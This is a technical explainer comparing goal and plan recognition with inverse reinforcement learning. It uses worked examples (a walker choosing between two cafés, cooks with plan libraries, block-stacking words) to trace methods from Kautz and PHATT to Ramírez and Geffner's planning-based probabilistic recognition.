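# Goal and Plan Recognition Compared with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

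## What an observer can infer from someone's actions

Goal recognition, plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for inferring an agent's goals, plans or rewards from its actions. In goal recognition, an observer sees part of someone's behaviour and infers which of several candidate goals the person is pursuing. Plan recognition also infers the person's course of action, including steps not yet taken. IRL looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour worthwhile. This function assigns a number to how much the person gains or loses in each situation. Engineers use such methods in robots that assist people and in dialogue systems that must guess what a user wants. Psychologists use them to model how people interpret one another's actions.

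A small example shows where the methods differ. A street is divided into cells numbered 0 to 10, with café A in cell 0 and café B in cell 10. A walker starts in cell 5, and each step to a neighbouring cell costs 1. The walker steps left to cell 4, but a gust of wind then pushes them to cell 6. B is now four steps away and A is six, yet the walker heads left again and continues to A.

The walker may prefer A by enough to take two extra steps to reach it, or may have liked both cafés equally, picked A at the start for no particular reason, and not reconsidered when the gust came. (This assumes that the walker knows the street and knows that both cafés are open; otherwise a mistaken belief would also explain the walk.) Both explanations fit every step, but they predict different choices if the same walker starts in cell 6 the next morning with nothing yet decided. Someone who prefers A that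 strongly will walk to A again, while someone who likes both equally will go to B, which is nearer.

The street is a simplified version of a navigation game from *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Human players had to steer a figure across a two-dimensional map to one of two equally desirable restaurants despite unexpected drift. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had posed the same puzzle earlier in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, which begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to her original destination. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. Her movements alone do not show which explanation is right, so an observer has to make assumptions about what people want and how they choose.

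### Desire, goal, plan and intention

"Why is the walker going left?" can be a question about any of four things, and it helps to distinguish them from the start.

A *desire* is a state of wanting. Desires come in degrees and can conflict. For example, the walker may want to sit in A and also want to sit in B, although nobody can do both at once. A *goal* is narrower than a desire because it is a condition that the walker is now trying to bring about, in this case being in cell 0. B can be as desirable as A without being the goal.

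A *plan* is a course of action that leads to the goal. The gust example shows why the two need separate names. In cell 5, the walker planned to take five steps left. After the first step, the wind pushed the walker to cell 6, from which the remaining four steps would lead only to cell 2. A walker who still reaches A has therefore revised the plan but kept the goal.

An *intention* is a goal or a plan that the walker has settled on. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account most of this literature follows, held that intention differs from desire because it involves commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) likewise says that intention "is not merely predominant desire". Cheng and colleagues, drawing on Bratman and John Searle, add that a person may have conflicting desires but not conflicting intentions. Another difference is that a desire can be fulfilled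 in any number of ways, while an intention has to be fulfilled in the right way. They illustrate this with an example from Roderick Chisholm. Tom wants to poison his uncle, and on the drive to buy the poison he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Tom has what he desired, but he has not carried out his intention.

People who have settled on an intention can still abandon it through weakness of will, or sensibly reconsider it when the world changes. Drawing on the philosophers, Cheng and colleagues claim only that someone with an intention will be less flexible than that person's desires alone would predict.

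The technical literature commonly uses the terms goal recognition, plan recognition and intention recognition interchangeably. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) does so too, after noting that they differ subtly. This does no harm in most applications, but the distinction matters on the street, where the goal soon becomes obvious and only the intention is in doubt.

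### The street as a planning problem

Goal and plan recognition mostly use the formal language of automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with computing sequences of actions. A standard notation is STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. A STRIPS problem consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, the facts that hold at the start, and the facts that must hold at the end (the goal).

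For the street, eleven facts suffice, one for each cell the walker might be in. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. It may also have a cost. "Step left from cell 5" has the precondition that the walker is in cell 5; it deletes that fact, adds the fact that the walker is in cell 4, and costs 1. In the notation of *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), performing action *a* in state *s* gives

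new state = (*s* without the facts that *a* deletes) together with the facts that *a* adds.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state produced by the actions before it, and the last state contains every goal fact. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is *optimal* if no other plan for the same goal has a lower cost. From cell 5, the optimal plan for A is five steps left, at a cost of 5. Stepping left, stepping back and then taking five steps left is also a plan for A, but it costs 7. An observer who sees the second plan can infer from the extra cost that the walker was either inefficient or briefly pursuing something else.

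Classical planning assumes that actions always have their stated effects and that nothing happens except the actions in the plan. The gust violates both assumptions, so an observer using classical planning cannot describe the wind. The observer can instead restart the problem after the gust, with cell 6 as the new initial state, and compute that the optimal plan now costs 6 for A and 4 for B.

### The street as a Markov decision process

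IRL describes the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which allows for chance. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The states are again the eleven cells, and the actions are "left" and "right". The transition probabilities, written T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance of landing in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. They account for the wind. For example, a step left from cell 5 might lead to cell 4 with probability 0.95 and, when a gust follows at once, to cell 6 with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

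The modeller decides what the state includes. When Baker and colleagues describe golf as an MDP, they include the position of the ball, the current hole, the score and the stroke number. A state can include a record of the past if the modeller adds one. In the street example so far, the state includes only the cell.

The reward function R assigns a number to each state and action. On the street, it could be −1 for every step, plus some amount for arriving at each café. Rewards can express how much better one café is than the other, whereas a goal is either reached or not. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 10 that is five steps away counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9.

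A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It covers more states than a plan does. For example, a policy for reaching A includes an action for cell 6, which the plan "five steps left" omits because the walker was not expected to be there. A walker following the policy therefore doesn't need to replan after the gust.

To compare actions, an observer needs their long-run worth. The value V(*s*) of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there onwards. The value Q(*s*, *a*) of an action in a state is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

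Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*′ that might come next. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, turn this into a model of someone with a single goal. Every move costs something until the agent arrives, arrival ends the costs, and there is no discounting, so γ = 1. Suppose that the walker's goal is A, that the walker chooses well from the next step on, and that gusts are too rare to matter in the arithmetic. In cell 6, a step left costs 1 and leaves five more to take, so Q(6, left) = −1 − 5 = −6. A step right costs 1 and leaves seven, so Q(6, right) = −8. Going the wrong way is worse by 2, one for the wasted step and one for undoing it.

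### From actions back to goals

A perfectly rational walker with goal A would never step right. But an observer who assumes perfection is in trouble as soon as a real person makes a slip, because a single wrong step would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is to assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, so that mistakes happen but costly ones are rare. In symbols,

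P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β Q(*s*, *b*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* available in *s*. The parameter β sets how closely behaviour follows value. At β = 0 the walker tosses a coin at every step, and as β grows the walker comes ever closer to always taking the best action. With β = 1 and the values just computed for cell 6, a walker whose goal is A steps left with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), which is about 0.88.

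This convenient model of error is not always a good one, because people also depart from the shortest path in ways that are not random. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who could walk to the grocery either east and then north or north and then east, in the same time, and who habitually goes north first because of a park. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour would rate the grocery about as likely as the workplace, because heading east is an efficient way to begin either trip.

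Given some model of how goals produce actions, Bayes' rule runs it in reverse:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to"; the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The last factor, the *prior*, is what the observer believed before seeing anything. Suppose that three walkers in ten go to A and seven go to B. In cell 5, as in cell 6, a step left has probability 0.88 if the goal is A and 0.12 if it is B. After the first step left, the probability that the goal is A rises from 0.3 to

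(0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76.

The gust doesn't change the figure, because the wind is equally likely to blow whichever café the walker is trying to reach. The next step left, out of cell 6, brings the figure to about 0.96.

Baker and colleagues call this procedure *inverse planning*, by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics. A Bayesian version of IRL has the same form, with a reward function in place of the goal. As *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out, Bayesian goal inference typically considers a finite set of candidates, such as two cafés, or simple symbolic goals. But reward functions form a continuum, and many of them will fit the same walk.

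An observer who is 96 per cent sure that the walker is heading for A has probably identified the walker's goal, but cannot tell from this calculation whether the walker prefers A or merely settled on it.

### Two traditions and one question

Goal and plan recognition developed mostly separately from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace goal and plan recognition to AI research of the late 1970s and describe its early use in dialogue systems that had to work out what a user meant. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, using econometrics as a model, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. An observer doing goal recognition usually starts with a partial sequence of actions and a list of candidate goals, and infers either one goal or a probability for each. IRL usually requires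 complete demonstrations and a known environment, from which the observer infers a reward function. Elhadad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had treated the fields as disjoint. This is a fair description of most of the work, although Baker and colleagues had already offered "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as two names for one idea.

Algebra partly settles where the two approaches coincide. It is harder to say whether an observer who infers rewards can represent a persistent intention at all. A policy on the street depends only on the walker's current cell, so it gives the same action probabilities to a walker who was heading for A and got blown into cell 6 as to one who started the day there. Albrecht and Stone call an agent "Markovian" if it chooses based only on its latest observation, whereas a commitment seems to carry over from earlier. However, Ruiz-Serra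 and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, locate an agent's intentions in its policy, so not everyone regards this as a difficulty.

If the two cafés have equal rewards, the walker has no reason to go left from cell 6. The observer can explain the walk by raising the reward at A, but if the walker had only settled on A without preferring it, the observer will expect the wrong café the next morning. Alternatively, the observer can keep the rewards equal and represent the choice the walker made in cell 5 in another part of the model.

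## Recognising plans from a library of known plans

In the earliest plan recognition systems, the observer's model contained plans but not rewards. The observer had a *plan library*, a hand-written collection of the ways people pursue each goal, and interpreted an action by looking for the entries that contained it.

*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) defines the task as inferring an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and organising those actions into a structure of goals and subgoals. The observer can see from this structure which steps remain. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR) Tutorial* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) still quotes the 1978 definition.

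Schmidt and colleagues first studied how people recognise plans. As Blaylock recounts in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (2001), participants received a description of someone's actions and paused at certain points to summarise what the person was trying to do. They gave a single hypothesis even when the actions fitted many. If they lacked details, they kept the hypothesis vague ("John is getting something to eat"), and if a later action contradicted it, they replaced it.

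The researchers' program, BELIEVER, followed the same pattern. It matched each observed action against a graph of expected actions, whose links recorded which actions made others possible. When an observation contradicted the graph, the program was supposed to generate revised hypotheses and select one, but Schmidt and colleagues never specified how. Unlike the participants, most later systems start with many hypotheses and discard those that stop fitting the observations.

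### The fewest plans that explain the actions

Henry Kautz and James Allen published one of the first logical theories of plan recognition in 1986, and Kautz developed it at length in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). The library in this theory is a hierarchy with two kinds of link. An "is a" link connects a specific action to a more general one, such as making spaghetti to making noodles. A "has part" link connects an action to its steps, so making a pasta dish is linked to making noodles, making a sauce and boiling the noodles. Activities such as preparing a meal, which are not steps in anything larger, are called *top-level plans*.

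An observer can use this hierarchy to infer a plan's steps from the plan. For example, anyone making spaghetti marinara will make marinara sauce at some point. But to recognise a plan, the observer has to infer the dish from the sauce. This doesn't follow from the hierarchy alone, because someone might make marinara sauce for a reason that is missing from the library. Kautz solved this by assuming that the library is complete.

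For example, a library might contain three dishes: spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto and chicken marinara. An observer sees a cook make spaghetti and then marinara sauce. The observer makes four assumptions.

1. Every step belongs to some plan in the library. The spaghetti is therefore for spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto, and the sauce is for spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara.
2. The library lists every variety of each action. If the cook is making a pasta dish and it isn't spaghetti pesto, it must be spaghetti marinara.
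3. Two kinds of action never coincide unless some entry in the library falls under both. Here no entry is both a pasta dish and a meat dish, so one dish cannot be spaghetti pesto and chicken marinara at once.
4. The cook is carrying out as few top-level plans as the observations allow.

The first three assumptions leave several possibilities open. The cook may be making only spaghetti marinara, or may be making two dishes, such as spaghetti pesto and chicken marinara. Under the fourth assumption, the observer checks whether a single dish could explain both actions and intersects the two lists:

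{spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto} ∩ {spaghetti marinara, chicken marinara} = {spaghetti marinara}.

The observer can now predict that the cook will boil the spaghetti. If the observer then learns that the cook is not making spaghetti marinara, no single dish fits, so the cook must be making two dishes, spaghetti pesto and chicken marinara. When several equally small explanations remain, the observer concludes only what they have in common.

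### What probability added

The explanation with the fewest plans may be far-fetched. Another of Kautz's examples has a library of four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Someone gets a gun and goes to a bank. Robbery alone explains both actions, while the innocent explanation needs two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque. An observer who minimises the number of plans therefore concludes that the person is robbing the bank.

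This can favour a much less probable explanation. Suppose that on a given day one person in 100 goes hunting, one in 10 cashes a cheque, and one in 100,000 robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one person in 1,000 does both, which makes the innocent explanation 100 times as probable as the robbery. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic approach has the advantage of taking into account that some plans are more common than others.

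Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman developed such an approach, culminating in a 1993 paper. According to *Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation*, they argued that plan recognition is largely inference under uncertainty, so a system must choose among explanations by their likelihood. They applied the approach to story understanding. Their program built a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, in which some variables represented events in the story and others represented plans that might explain them. Standard algorithms then computed the probability of each plan.

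The networks were difficult to scale. A plan in a library usually has blanks to fill in, such as which supermarket or which kind of noodles, so a short library can describe an unlimited number of particular plans. A logical system can deduce what goes in the blanks, but a network needs separate variables for the particular plans it compares. Mirsky and colleagues cite building these networks on the fly as a limitation of the work.

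### Several goals at once, and abandoned goals

Cooks often alternate between two dishes. Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman's recogniser PHATT, which they described in full in 2009, handles this by modelling how someone carries out plans as well as what the plans contain. They treat the library as a grammar. A meal breaks down into dishes and steps, just as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words. Each breakdown forms a tree, and recognising a plan means finding the trees that could have produced the observed actions. A set of trees that accounts for all the actions is an *explanation*.

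In their model, the actor first chooses one or more goals and a way of pursuing each. From then on, the actor repeatedly picks a step from the *pending set*, which contains every step whose prerequisites within the plan are complete. Suppose that a cook is making spaghetti marinara and a pudding. The spaghetti must exist before the cook can boil it, the sauce can come at any time, and the milk for the pudding must be warm before the powder goes in. At the start, the pending set is

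{make spaghetti, make sauce, warm milk}.

Once the cook has made the spaghetti, "boil spaghetti" takes its place in the set. If the cook then warms the milk, "stir in powder" becomes pending too. The switch from pasta to pudding needs no special treatment, because the pending set contains steps from both dishes throughout. If the cook picks pending steps at random, the probability of an explanation together with the observed actions is

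P(goals) × P(ways of pursuing them) × 1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × …,

where *n*₁ is the size of the pending set before the first action, *n*₂ its size before the second, and so on. For the two actions just described, the last factors are 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The observer computes this product for every explanation and rescales, as with the two cafés. Doing so requires the complete set of explanations, which can be very large.

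This model makes the strong assumption that a goal stays open until the actor completes it. An observer who never questions this will keep expecting the cook to boil spaghetti even after the cook has thrown it away. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called recognising abandoned plans an open problem and offered an implemented solution based on probabilistic model revision, in which the observer gives up a model that the evidence no longer supports.

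The pending set shows how such evidence can build up. Suppose that half the pending steps belong to the pasta dish, and that the cook takes five steps in a row that all belong to something else. A cook who was still making the pasta and picked steps at random would do this with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. A cook who had dropped the pasta would do it for certain. If cooks drop a dish at this stage one time in ten, the probability that this cook has dropped it rises from 0.1 to

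0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.031) ≈ 0.78.

The weak point is the assumption that the cook picks steps at random. A cook who always finishes the pudding before returning to the pasta would take the same five steps without having abandoned either dish.

Another way to detect abandonment is to look for steps that are inefficient for the goal. *Detecting commitment abandonment by monitoring sub optimal steps* does this without a plan library, for agents that have promised to achieve goals for one another, and reports success "in nearly all cases". It notes that the problem is hard because agents also stray from the best plan when they are pursuing several goals or can't do any better.

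PHATT's assumption helps on the street with two cafés. An observer whose library contains "keep stepping left until you reach A" marks that plan as begun at the first step and keeps it open after the gust, whether or not the walker prefers A. The observer can therefore predict that the walker will continue to A today. But the library doesn't record how much the walker likes either café, so the observer can predict tomorrow's choice only from how often people choose each one.

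### Being watched and wanting to be understood

The cook in these examples takes no notice of the observer, a setting researchers call *keyhole recognition*. In *intended recognition*, the actor wants the observer to work out the plan and acts to make this easy. Conversation is the main example. In *adversarial recognition*, the actor tries to hide the plan.

Blaylock illustrates intended recognition with someone who asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, the robot should tell the time. If the person has been arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear, it should name the brand. If the person and the robot are trapped in a burning room and the person is holding duct tape and a pencil, it need only answer "yes". The speaker expects the listener to use the context, and says only what the listener needs to identify the plan.

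Conversation also reveals mistaken plans. Suppose a cook wants to thicken a sauce and asks where the baking soda is, having confused it with cornflour. Because no recipe thickens a sauce with baking soda, an observer who matches the question against a library will find nothing or conclude that the cook is baking a cake.

Martha Pollack addressed this problem in *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986). Earlier models of conversation had assumed that both parties have the same beliefs about what actions do. Pollack dropped that assumption and distinguished two senses of "plan". The first is a recipe, a series of steps that leads to a goal whether or not anyone follows it. The second is a state of mind, made up of intentions to take certain steps and beliefs about what those steps will achieve. The cook has a plan in the second sense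 even though no such recipe exists.

The observer can use this to decide how to respond. Pollack linked each judgement that a plan is invalid to a particular difference between the actor's beliefs and the observer's. Here the difference is a single belief about baking soda. The helpful reply is therefore to point to the cornflour, because handing over the baking soda would answer the question but ruin the sauce.

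Pollack's second sense is close to what philosophers mean by an intention, but a program that matches actions to recipes does not recognise intentions in that sense. Mirsky and colleagues advise researchers to avoid the term "intent recognition" altogether. They point out that some philosophers use "intent" for a commitment to carrying out a plan, while in the military it may refer to what the senior officer wanted to happen.

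### The limits of libraries

Assuming that actor and observer share their beliefs makes a plan library easier to build. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) explains that one predefined library can serve everybody if everyone's knowledge of planning is valid and complete. But a library doesn't help with a plan its builder didn't foresee. Systems that rely on complete stored plans "simply fail" when they meet a new one, according to *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990).

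Kautz accepted this limitation deliberately. An observer who can construct new plans by chaining actions together has infinitely many to consider, and Kautz saw no way yet to control that search. He therefore recommended the method for stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal in advance. Albrecht and Stone note that even then, the number of combined hypotheses can grow exponentially with complex hierarchies.

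Libraries also take a lot of work to write. *GAPRec 2011* (2011), the proceedings of a workshop on goal, activity and plan recognition, records participants' concern about how many libraries a common set of test problems would need. Researchers had been writing their own libraries, each suited to one research question, which made it hard to compare methods.

### Hierarchies with preconditions and probabilities

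A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) keeps the layered structure of a plan library and adds the preconditions and effects of classical planning. It has compound tasks, such as "make soup", and primitive tasks, such as "chop onion". A *method* breaks a compound task into smaller tasks. A planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain, in an order in which someone could perform them.

In 2018, Höller and colleagues used an HTN planner to check which goals could explain a series of observed actions. Their recogniser only accepts or rejects a goal. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, replaced this verdict with a probability for each goal. For a goal *g* and a starting state *s*, they model how the observations *o* come about in three stages:

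P(*o*, π, *N* | *g*, *s*) = P(*N* | *g*) × P(π | *N*, *s*) × P(*o* | π).

In the first stage, the actor breaks the goal down into a set of primitive actions *N*, with a Boltzmann-rational preference for lower-cost methods. The actor then puts these actions into a workable order π by repeatedly picking one at random from those currently available, much as in PHATT. The last stage accounts for actions the observer may have missed and for not knowing how far the actor has got. If every stopping point is equally likely, a four-step plan has a one-in-five chance of being exactly two steps along and a nine-step plan has a one-in-ten chance, so the shorter plan is favoured when both fit the observations.

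Adding up every possible plan would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues compare two plans for each goal: the best one that includes the observed actions and the best one overall. Suppose soup has two plans, with costs of 4 and 8, stew has one plan, with a cost of 10, and the observed actions fit only the second soup plan and the stew plan. A recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost fitting plan will choose soup. But a cook who wanted soup could have used the plan with a cost of 4, while the observed actions fit the best plan for stew. In a simplified version of the method that uses only costs, the likelihood of the observed actions under soup is e⁻⁴ times their likelihood under stew, so with equal priors stew has a probability of about 0.98.

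Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 possible goals. To save time, they computed probabilities for at most five candidate goals per case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first choice was correct.

| Share of actions observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
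| Zhang and colleagues, no gaps | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Höller and colleagues, no gaps | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, a fifth of actions removed | 4.9 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| Höller and colleagues, a fifth of actions removed | 4.0 | 22.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |

The three-stage model does better early on but worse later. Its early advantage almost disappears when there are gaps in the observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that planners generated the test cases by minimising cost, which favours a recogniser that looks for low-cost plans. This is a fair explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how either method would do with human cooks.

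The new method scores much higher when a case counts as correct if the right goal is among its top three, reaching 71.8 per cent at the 40 per cent mark and over 96 per cent from 60 per cent onwards. But the older recogniser gives only one answer, so part of this gain comes from having three guesses. The same caution applies to a second test, on a standard set of emergency-response plans called Monroe. After a tenth of the actions, the new method's top three included the right goal in 65 per cent of cases, against 30 per cent for the older recogniser. Both reached 100 per cent once they had seen 30 per cent of the plan. In the kitchen test, the new method took an average of 23.9 seconds per case and the older one 5.1.

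Zhang and colleagues also looked at irrelevant actions. When they added the step of pouring milk into a second pan to a case of a cook making spaghetti carbonara, the older recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead added spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. In the new framework, a plan may contain actions that serve no part of the goal, and each one lowers the goal's probability without ruling it out. This result remains theoretical because Zhang and colleagues had no planner that could insert such actions.

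Someone still has to write down the methods for every task in an HTN. In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed avoiding that work by having a planner construct the plans from a description of the individual actions.

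## Recognising goals with a planner

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the observer's library with a list of candidate goals and a domain model, which describes each action's preconditions, effects and cost. A planner then constructs plans for each goal when the observer needs them.

Using a planner instead of a plan library makes combined goals easier to handle. A STRIPS goal is a set of facts, so an observer who wonders whether a cook is making both pasta and a pudding can put the facts for both dishes into one goal and run the planner. With a library, someone has to work out which plans for the separate dishes also work together. The observer can also treat a missing action as evidence. If the observer would have noticed the cook switching on the oven but didn't see it happen, the observer deletes that action from the model, so the planner finds only plans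 that don't use it.

### Goals whose best plans fit the actions

The 2009 method assumes that the actor is perfectly rational and therefore follows an optimal plan. A plan *contains* the observations if the observed actions occur in it in the same order, with or without other actions in between. For example, the plan *a, b, c, d, e, a* contains *b, d, a* but not *b, d, c*. A goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it contains them.

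In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an actor rearranges a single stack of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. An observer sees the actor take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The observer then uses a planner to find the shortest plan for each word that includes these three actions. The plan for "tray" still takes 14 actions and the other two take more, so "tray" is the only goal that explains what the actor did.

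Finding the exact set of goals took 20 minutes or more on average for similar problems with about 20 candidate words. A rough estimate made without search took about a third of a second, and the goals it selected overlapped with the exact set by 74 to 94 per cent, depending on how many actions the observer saw.

A more serious weakness of the definition is that one detour can rule out every goal. Suppose that the walker on the street with two cafés steps right out of cell 5, then turns round and walks left. No optimal plan for A includes a step right, and no optimal plan for B includes a step left, so the method rules out both cafés, although the walker must be going somewhere. The method also treats all the remaining goals as equally good. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledged that it only filters goals, and suggested weighting each goal by how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching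 it.

### What a detour costs

Ramírez and Geffner developed that idea the following year in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), which uses ordinary, unmodified planners to compute a probability for every goal.

The observer first adds one fact to the domain model for each observed action. The first observed action makes its fact true. Each later one makes its fact true only if the fact for the previous observation is already true. The last of these facts is therefore true at the end of a plan exactly when the plan contains all the observations in order.

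The observer then calls the planner twice for each goal *G*. In one call, the plan must achieve *G* and make the last fact true. Its cost is c(*G*, *O*), the cost of reaching the goal in a way that contains the observations *O*. In the other call, the plan must achieve *G* and leave the last fact false, which gives c(*G*, not *O*). The difference between them is

Δ(*G*, *O*) = c(*G*, *O*) − c(*G*, not *O*).

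A negative Δ means that the observed actions are on the cheaper way to the goal, and a positive Δ means that they are a detour. To turn this into a probability, Ramírez and Geffner assume that cheaper plans are exponentially more likely. This is the Boltzmann assumption from the street example, applied to whole plans instead of single steps. It gives

P(*O* | *G*) / P(not *O* | *G*) = exp(−βΔ).

The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, so

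P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

As before, Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior to give each goal's posterior probability.

On the street, every plan for A from cell 5 has to include the step left out of cell 5. No plan avoids it, so c(A, not *O*) is infinite, Δ is minus infinity and P(*O* | A) is 1. A plan for B costs 7 with that step and 5 without it, so Δ is 2 and, with β = 1, P(*O* | B) is about 0.12. If three walkers in ten go to A, as before, the probability of A after one step is

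0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.78.

The step-by-step model gave 0.76.

Ramírez and Geffner compare the cost of a plan that fits the observations with that of a plan that avoids them, rather than with c(*G*), the plain cost of the goal. They explain the choice with three goals on a grid that has no diagonal moves. All three lie above the actor, but only the middle one is directly above. The actor's first move is up. This adds nothing to the cost of any goal, so the 2009 method cannot separate them. Avoiding the move would add 2 to the cost of the middle goal, for a step aside and a step back, and nothing to the cost of the outer ones. With β = 1, the move has a likelihood of 0.88 under the middle goal and 0.5 under each of the others. If the priors are equal, the posteriors are 0.47 for the middle goal and 0.27 for each outer one. This is reasonable, because someone heading for an outer goal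 could just as well have started sideways.

### The Noisy Walk

The paper's main example is a walk on an 11-by-11 grid. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of six goals, A to F. Horizontal and vertical moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2. The actor reaches E by an indirect route that fits no optimal plan for any goal, so the 2009 method would reject all six.

After step 6, the costs for goal A are

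c(A, *O*) = 7 + 3√2 ≈ 11.24 and c(A, not *O*) = 1 + 5√2 ≈ 8.07,

which makes Δ about 3.17. For goal C, Δ is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With β = 1, the walk so far has a likelihood of 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04 under A and 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30 under C. If the priors are equal, C is between seven and eight times as probable as A.

Both differences are positive, so the walk is a poor route to either goal, and C is more probable than A only because its difference is smaller. The actor is going to neither. The most probable goals are A, B and C up to step 3, and C and D after step 7. E becomes the single most probable goal only after step 11.

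### One plan standing in for many

The formula rests on an approximation that is easy to miss. People can usually reach a goal in several ways, so the exact likelihood is a sum over all the plans for *G* that contain the observations:

P(*O* | *G*) = Σ P(π | *G*).

The 2010 method keeps only the largest term, which belongs to the lowest-cost plan. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations, an actor who picks among them at random will produce the observations a quarter of the time. But the lowest-cost plans with and without the observations have the same cost, so Δ is 0 and the formula gives a probability of one half.

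Ramírez and Geffner give this example. They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost. A grid with many equally short routes meets neither condition well.

Baker and colleagues had independently developed a similar inversion for MDPs. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this approach requires the value of every action in every state for every goal, as well as a complete record of the actor's actions. Their method needs two plan costs per goal and allows gaps in the record, but it assumes that both actor and observer know the initial state. It also assumes that actions have deterministic effects, so it still cannot model the gust of wind.

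### The 2010 tests

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems: spelling words with blocks, moving keys around a grid, delivering packages, attacking computer networks, and recognising activities on a campus and in a kitchen. They averaged each result over 15 problems. An optimal planner computed exact costs, and a much faster "greedy" planner stopped at the first plan it found, whatever its cost.

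Block Words, with 20 candidate words, shows the trade-off best. Each problem required 40 planner calls. In the table, a problem counts as correct if the true word was among those tied for most probable.

| Share of actions observed | Optimal planner: correct | Words tied | Seconds | Greedy planner: correct | Words tied | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 1,184 | 0% | 1.7 | 53 |
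| 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 1,269 | 50% | 2.0 | 53 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.2 | 1,423 | 54% | 1.2 | 53 |
| 70% | 100% | 1.3 | 1,788 | 73% | 1.2 | 53 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 2,100 | 73% | 1.1 | 53 |

With exact costs, the true word was always in the leading group, although the group contained six words when only a tenth of the actions were observed. The greedy planner was over twenty times as fast, but errors in its costs carried over into Δ, and it missed the true word in more than a quarter of cases even when the whole plan was observed. It did much better on other problems. In the delivery problems with half the actions observed, it was right every time and took about 5 seconds, compared with 813 seconds for the optimal planner.

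These tests provide limited evidence of how well the method handles imperfect actors, which it was designed to do. In four of the six sets, the observed actions came from optimal plans. The exceptions were the campus and kitchen problems, which had only two and three candidate goals.

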